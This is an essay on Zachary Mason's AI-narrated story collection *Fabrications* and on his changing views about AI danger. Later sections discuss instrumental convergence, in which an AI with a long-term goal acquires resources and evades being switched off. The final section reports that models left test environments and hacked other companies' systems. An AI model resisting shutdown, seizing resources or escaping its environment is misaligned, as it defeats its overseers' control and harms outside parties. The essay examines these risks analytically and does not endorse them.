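*Fabrications*, which Grove Press published on 1 December 2026, contains 15 stories, each narrated by an AI. In Literary Hub's *Zachary Mason on Writing In the Voice of AI* (2026), Mason told the critic Jane Ciabattari that he began the book after *The Lost Books of the Odyssey*, intending to write down the stories AIs would tell themselves, "in effect, their mythology". He first called it "The Machine Edda", after the medieval Icelandic books that preserve most of what we know of Norse myth. He still likes that title but admits it means nothing to most people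 outside Iceland. He then considered "Memory Atlas", partly in honour of Aby Warburg, an art historian who tried to map how ideas passed from the classical world to the modern one.

Mason said the book took fifteen years, compared with his usual ten. It probably took longer, because the magazine Guernica published a piece called "The Machine Edda" in 2008.

The original plan "didn't work at all", in Mason's words. He returned to it occasionally, and after more than a decade suddenly saw how to write something "peripherally connected" to it. The problem was probably the premise. The myths of AIs as foreign as Lem's ocean should mean nothing to us, so myths that did mean something to us would make the AIs seem human.

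The books Mason had in mind as parallels don't try to solve this problem. One was Lem's *The Cyberiad*, about two vain robot inventors who constantly try to outdo each other. The others were Italo Calvino's *Cosmicomics* and *t zero*, whose usual narrator, Qfwfq, was present at the Big Bang and mainly remembers his neighbours there. Lem's endlessly talkative robots are the opposite of the other model he gave Mason, an alien mind that nobody can talk to.

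In the published book, the AIs talk largely about the people they work for. Grove Atlantic outlines three of the stories:

- In "Kami", AIs represent natural phenomena, which makes nature a legal person, with serious consequences. The title is the Japanese word for the spirits that Shinto associates with places such as mountains and rivers. The legal idea is real, since New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it human guardians. Mason hands the guardian's job to a machine.
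- In "Ouroboros", named after the snake that eats its own tail, a hedge fund manager frees his AI from the usual constraints so that it can make him billions. He dies, and over the following centuries the AI clones him several times.
- In "Lamina", a medical program implanted in the mind of a woman with dementia reassures her and helps her keep track of her life.

Two of these stories reverse parts of *Void Star*. In the novel, Cromwell uses AI in the hope of living forever, whereas the hedge fund manager gets something like immortality because his AI keeps bringing him back. The implant in "Lamina" derives from Irina's, but it remembers for someone who cannot, and it narrates the story.

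"Ouroboros" also begins like a Frankenstein plot, with a greedy man removing the safeguards from a powerful machine, but the machine stays loyal for centuries. Grove compares it to "a familiar left without a companion". If the AI feels that way in the story itself, Mason has avoided one of his stock plots by moving towards the other, because a machine that misses its owner is somewhat like Pinocchio.

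### "Notes on Ethology"

Literary Hub's *Notes on Ethology* (2026) reprints a story from the collection. Ethology is the study of animal behaviour, and the story is a list of an AI's observations of human beings, written much as a zoologist might describe baboons. The AI notes that humans are social primates and that dominant males shape their communities. Now and then a subordinate male takes power by promising to abolish rank, then behaves like any other dominant male, which always comes as a surprise. The AI also observes that the wealthy relax by briefly returning to their ancestors' way of life, which is why they hunt, fish and hike.

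Mason characterizes the AI narrator through what it finds odd about people, so he does not have to explain how it works. The narrator notes that people have access to only a tiny fraction of what goes on in their own brains, so it presumably has access to much more of what goes on in its own. It also remarks that people can rewrite their minds only slightly. It says that "historically" nobody could copy a human mind, which implies that somebody now can.

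Its strangest remark, about death, isn't hostile but is more chilling than a threat would be. The narrator says that people's thoughts were lost when they died, and that this terrified them "despite their essential similarity". To the narrator, people are so alike that losing one hardly matters.

Most of the other notes are less alien, because their contents come from popular science. Readers of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* will recognize the claim that people have one slow, rational mind and one fast, emotional one, and readers of Richard Dawkins will recognize the claim that people are the disposable vessels of their genes. When the narrator says that human geniuses are "upper servants at best", it sounds more like a computer scientist who has worked for large companies than like an AI.

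One note suggests that Mason knows this and is making fun of the narrator too. In it, the narrator says that people once thought they were the main fact of the universe, gave up that idea, and then returned to it by suspecting that the universe is as it is because it had to produce someone to observe it (a form of the anthropic principle). The narrator complains that people never ask how much of a mind such an observer needs, and whether a bacterium, a dog, a human being or "one of us" would do. If only an AI will do, the universe exists for the sake of AIs, and the narrator shows the same vanity it has just described in people.

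### Whether the narrators remain alien

People in *Void Star* see AIs from outside and mostly fail to understand them, while the AIs in *Fabrications* speak in good English that readers can follow. The drawback is that a first-person voice almost forces a reader to imagine a person behind it.

The published reviews mostly treat the AIs as a way of writing about people. Booklist said that Mason uses AI as "a literary device for examining memory, grief, identity, and obligation" and that his narrators reveal as much about human frailty as about machine consciousness. Publishers Weekly called the book a meditation on the human condition and took comfort in the idea that machines may know more than us but "at least we have lived". Foreword Reviews also found the stories illuminating about being human. These critics all liked the book, and none objected to this use of AI. Michael Magras of Shelf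 Awareness paid more attention to the machines, but treated them as a technology that spreads everywhere and destroys as much as it builds. Kirkus Reviews called the collection "audacious". All these remarks come from excerpts that Grove Atlantic chose to promote the book, so any complaints the reviewers had are missing.

Mason takes the other side. In *Zachary Mason’s Book Notes music playlist for his story collection Fabrications* (largeheartedboy, 2026), he wrote that he was after "an emotional weight in inhuman elements formally arranged". His example was Steve Reich's *Music for 18 Musicians*, an hour of slowly shifting repeated patterns that many people find moving, although it has no story and expresses no particular person's feelings. He listened to melancholy, heavily patterned music while writing to get into the narrators' perspectives. He also told Ciabattari that his AIs are not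 there to praise or blame humanity, which is simply "a given that they have to work with".

"Notes on Ethology" only partly achieves this. The list form is suitably inhuman, and the remark about death has the indifference Mason describes. But the jokes about politics and rich people on hiking trips are satire, and a satirist has to care how people behave. *Void Star* kept its AIs stranger for longer, but had to reveal very little about them to do so.

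### The stories as evidence of what Mason believes

Magras wrote that Mason "speaks from authority" and called the stories "undoubtedly prescient". Mason, however, wrote for largeheartedboy that the worlds he sketches are no doubt "mostly wrong", though probably right about a few things.

Mason's plots are a particularly poor guide to his opinions. In 2017 he dismissed speculation about the dangers of AI as "more or less bosh", although someone who read *Void Star* that year might have concluded that he worried a great deal about powerful AIs. He could use a hijacking AI as the threat in a thriller without expecting one in reality.

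The fiction is better evidence of Mason's views when it agrees with something he has said in his own name. The narrator of "Notes on Ethology" says that people assume AIs find them fascinating and want to be like them, and that people treat their most primitive emotions as the source of all value. Mason made the first point in his essay nine years earlier, where he also wrote that human emotion looks, from a distance, like "an evolved set of behavioral heuristics". He told Morgan in 2017 that he did not think AI would go exactly as it does in *Void Star*, "but kind of like that", and that AIs would fairly soon be writing most of the world's software.

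## What Mason has said about AI and its dangers, 2010 to 2026

Mason has spoken about AI in his own name mostly while promoting his books, so nearly all his statements come from 2010, 2017 and 2026. In all three years he said that no existing machine thinks, but how much he expects from machines that don't think seems to have changed.

### What he counts as real AI

In a 2010 interview about *The Lost Books of the Odyssey*, Mason said "the first thing to notice about AI is that there isn't any". He thought researchers knew little more about how the mind computes than they had in 1950. BLDGBLOG's *The World as a Hieroglyph of Spatial Relationships Yet to be Interpreted* quoted the interview a few years later.

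The interviewer brought up text-mining programs, which pick out key phrases from hundreds of thousands of pages. Mason replied that such programs manipulate text statistically without understanding it. He thought most people in the business knew this but could not risk admitting it, and he called companies' claims that their algorithms understood text "fatuous marketing-speak".

Mason defined real AI as a machine that thinks, and classed everything else, including his own CorMet, as pattern recognition. This definition depends on how a machine works, so behavior alone cannot satisfy it. (In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by its conversation instead.) Mason also predicted that statistical programs would reach a "hard boundary" they could not cross without a full model of cognition. That prediction could fail even if the definition was sound, because a program might cross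 the boundary without thinking.

Mason was then interested in building computational models of design. He told BLDGBLOG that design problems are rich but require fairly little background knowledge. To design a chair, for example, a program needs information about legs, seats and sitting, but not about politics. He thought the physical world was much harder. A drone flies well because GPS gives its position and the sky is empty except for "the odd migratory bird", whereas a robot crossing a furnished room in changing light has neither advantage.

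### The forecasts of 2017

Mason's forecasts from 2017, the year *Void Star* came out, are hard to reconcile. He told Morgan that AI was still basically pattern recognition. It could not yet understand language or generate designs, but he thought it probably would "fairly soon", and that AIs would then do most of the world's programming and industrial design. But in May he told Berkeleyside (2017) that he did not see "any radical, qualitative advances coming". He expected only that driverless cars would probably become ubiquitous and that recommendation systems would get better at profiting from people's attention. In July he wrote that real AI was "as far away as ever".

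Perhaps Mason meant decades by "fairly soon", and his answer to Berkeleyside covered only the next few years. Even so, the prediction conflicts with what he had said in 2010. If a program cannot understand language without a model of cognition, and nobody was close to having one, it is hard to see why programs would understand language fairly soon.

Mason also told Morgan that AI was about where physics had been in 1500, when some people were onto something while eminent professors studied the humours, the bodily fluids that supposedly governed health. "Nobody really knows anything about it," he said of AI, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's timetable for it, including his.

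He was much more definite about the danger from AI. When Berkeleyside asked about Elon Musk's fear that AIs might take over the world, Mason called it "utter nonsense" and suggested that Musk had seen too many science fiction movies. He was less optimistic about the climate, telling Morgan that runaway climate change seemed fairly likely.

### "AI actually working, kind of"

In December 2026, Mason wrote for largeheartedboy that "AI actually working, kind of" was probably a turning point in history on the scale of the Renaissance or the discovery of bronze, and admitted that this sounded like boosterism. He still described present systems as "statistical models of the Internet cajoled and prodded in various ways". He thought future AIs would really be artificial minds, and wondered whether they would read *Fabrications* and see something of themselves in it.

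Mason had therefore kept his definition of real AI but dropped his low expectations of pattern recognition. He did not explain what had changed his mind or say whether he thought the hard boundary was still ahead, though his words "kind of" leave that possibility open.

The change matters for his views on danger, because one of his main reasons for not worrying in 2017 was that real AI did not exist. A technology can change history without thinking, as bronze did. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Finn of Arizona State University similarly argues that people can disagree harmlessly about whether a machine is intelligent until their boss decides that it is and replaces them with it.

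Mason does not seem to have commented publicly in 2026 on AI risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). His fullest argument about the dangers of AI is still the one he published in 2017, and it is unclear whether he stands by it.

### The argument that AI danger is "more or less bosh"

Mason discussed the dangers of AI in an essay that FSG Work in Progress published on 19 July 2017, three months after *Void Star* and a year before *Metamorphica*. He argued that speculating about them made people feel "agreeably imperiled" and philosophically deep, but that everything he had seen on the subject was "more or less bosh".

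All of Mason's reasons concern AIs that act on their own, and he took misuse by people more seriously. In the Wired article reposted by GotchaMobi, Locke reported that Mason wrote *Void Star* partly to show where the motives of the technology elite might lead. The PopMatters reviewer thought that Mason set out the problems of coming technology "very persuasively", and put AI first among them.

Nobody appears to have answered the essay directly, so the objections to it are general ones that people have raised against similar arguments.

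**Mason argued that real AI did not exist and was not near.** He said that recent successes, such as those of Google's DeepMind, used algorithms from the 1950s with "a fresh coat of paint" and much more computing power and data. The victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the world's best Go players did not change his mind. He was partly right about the history, because neural networks that learn do date from the 1950s, although AlphaGo also relied on methods from the 1980s and 2000s. But he greatly underestimated how far this approach would go. Five weeks before his essay came out, Google researchers had posted their paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

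The literary scholar Ted Underwood has observed that the rapid progress of the past decade came from training models on huge and varied collections of text and images, not from discovering the core of intelligence. This supports Mason's view that nobody has found the theory of thought he was looking for, but it also means that AI developers could make a lot of progress without it.

Even if he had been right about the pace, that would only have meant the danger was distant. People who expect a dangerous technology in thirty years still have something to prepare for, and thirty years to do it.

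**An AI would not share human concerns.** Mason imagined that an AI would be indifferent to human emotion and political power and would much rather "spend a few billion years thinking about number theory". The AI narrator of "Notes on Ethology", which Literary Hub reprinted, complains that people see AIs as "degraded images of themselves".

Many of the people Mason was dismissing agree with him on this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger widely known, argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They disagree with him about what follows, because an AI that is indifferent to people can still harm them. For example, nobody in San Francisco wanted to harm the Xerces blue butterfly, but it died out in the 1940s after the city built over the dunes where it lived.

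Nate Soares draws the most extreme conclusion. In an interview with Yascha Mounk about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares defined superintelligence as AI better than the best human at every mental task, and said that if anyone builds it, everybody on the planet will most likely die. He and Yudkowsky expect that such an AI would have other uses for what people need to live, not that it would hate them.

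Mason's premise also assumes a mind that develops apart from people, but current AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing and could pick up human concerns from it, including the desire for power. He doubted that AIs would "by default" care much about the world, but companies train them to do things in the world because customers pay for that.

Mason thought an AI would probably not want power for its own sake. He wrote that it would want to rule the world about as much as you want to rule the hard drives in a distant server farm. He conceded that the hard drives might be "useful, even necessary, for your goals", but thought you would rather ignore the problem of ruling them.

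That concession is close to the standard reply. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. Bostrom later developed this idea and called it "instrumental convergence".

Suppose, for example, that people have a fixed chance p of switching off Mason's number theorist each year. On average it will run for 1/p years, so a 10% chance gives it ten years. To run for a billion years, it would have to reduce the chance to one in a billion, which would be hard while people still controlled the switch. It would also need a billion years' worth of electricity. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly made much the same point, suggesting that a program told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, might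 take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers.

The comparison with a server farm leaves this out. You are happy to let other people run the hard drives because they rent you space cheaply and cannot switch you off.

The reply also has limits, since it works best for an AI with one enormous, long-term goal. An AI whose goal is to prove a single theorem and stop would gain little from seizing power, and might be shut down if it tried and failed. Mason could reasonably have said that most AIs would be like this. He would then have needed to explain why nobody would build the other kind, by accident or on purpose.

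Mason suggested that intelligence might have a ceiling and only be able to become "so super", just as a souped-up Turing machine is still a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that, given enough time and memory, can compute anything an ordinary computer can. But this equivalence ignores speed, and in practice it matters a great deal whether a computer takes a second or a year to finish.

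His other example is better. He thought that even a "demigod-like super-AI" with all the world's financial data might manage the economy no better than past chairs of the Federal Reserve. Some systems are hard to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If economies behave like this, great intelligence would help less than one might think. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more fully that AI is unlikely to far exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks, and Underwood cites their argument with approval.

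But a ceiling would make people safe only if it were low in the areas that matter. An AI that could not run the economy well might still be dangerous if it were better than its opponents at breaking into computers, or about as good and running as thousands of copies.

Mason expected AIs to be significant in the future "but not shape it entirely", and compared them to the airplane. Some people had predicted that the airplane would end war, but Mason pointed out that battlefields are still complicated and that some effective forces have no aircraft at all. The comparison is a sensible warning against grand predictions but a poor argument against danger, because bombing from airplanes killed hundreds of thousands of people in cities during the Second World War.

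The comparison also fits badly with the rest of his essay, because an airplane goes where its pilot wants, but the AI that prefers number theory has interests of its own.

Mason was most confident about the claims that mattered least in the long run. He stated flatly that there were no AIs and had been almost no progress, but these claims could only show that the danger was not immediate. He hedged his reasons for thinking that a powerful AI would be harmless with "probably", "maybe" and "I'd imagine". Those reasons justify doubting the predictions of disaster, but not calling them "bosh".

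### How his forecasts compare with 2026

Mason's forecast to Morgan, that AI would write most of the world's software, has held up best. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though one would expect this to happen there first. His remark to Berkeleyside that no radical advances were coming was wrong. Ciabattari, in her interview for Literary Hub, suggested that *Void Star* might now seem closer to realistic fiction than it did in 2017.

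In the draft Mason described to BLDGBLOG in 2010, software development consists largely of reaching "some sort of shared understanding" with AIs whose code nobody can follow. Programmers today do spend much of their time explaining to an AI what they want, but both sides use ordinary English. In *Void Star*, a program could think or chat but not both, whereas the AIs that now write the best code also converse fluently.

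Mason argued that abstract subjects such as number theory would probably come more naturally than the physical world to minds that did not evolve in it. This was a surprisingly good guess, as AI systems have since proved new results in number theory.

A more mundane reason than the one Mason gave may be that a computer can check a formal proof automatically, so an AI can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. These AIs also did not choose number theory as a pastime, since people set them the problems. The contrast he drew with vision has weakened too, because models that can write proofs can also describe photographs, a task he had said gave AI "a miserable time".

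The evidence on danger is more awkward for him. Finn writes that by October 2026 there was an urgent public debate about how to govern AI, started by reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had left their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

A model can do this without wanting to rule anything, because other people's computers can be useful for ordinary tasks, as Mason had conceded about the server farm. The incidents are weak evidence about catastrophe, since breaking into companies' systems is a long way from taking over the world. But even if Mason was right that an AI would not want power, they count against his inference that it would therefore not be dangerous, and his case against worrying depended heavily on that inference.
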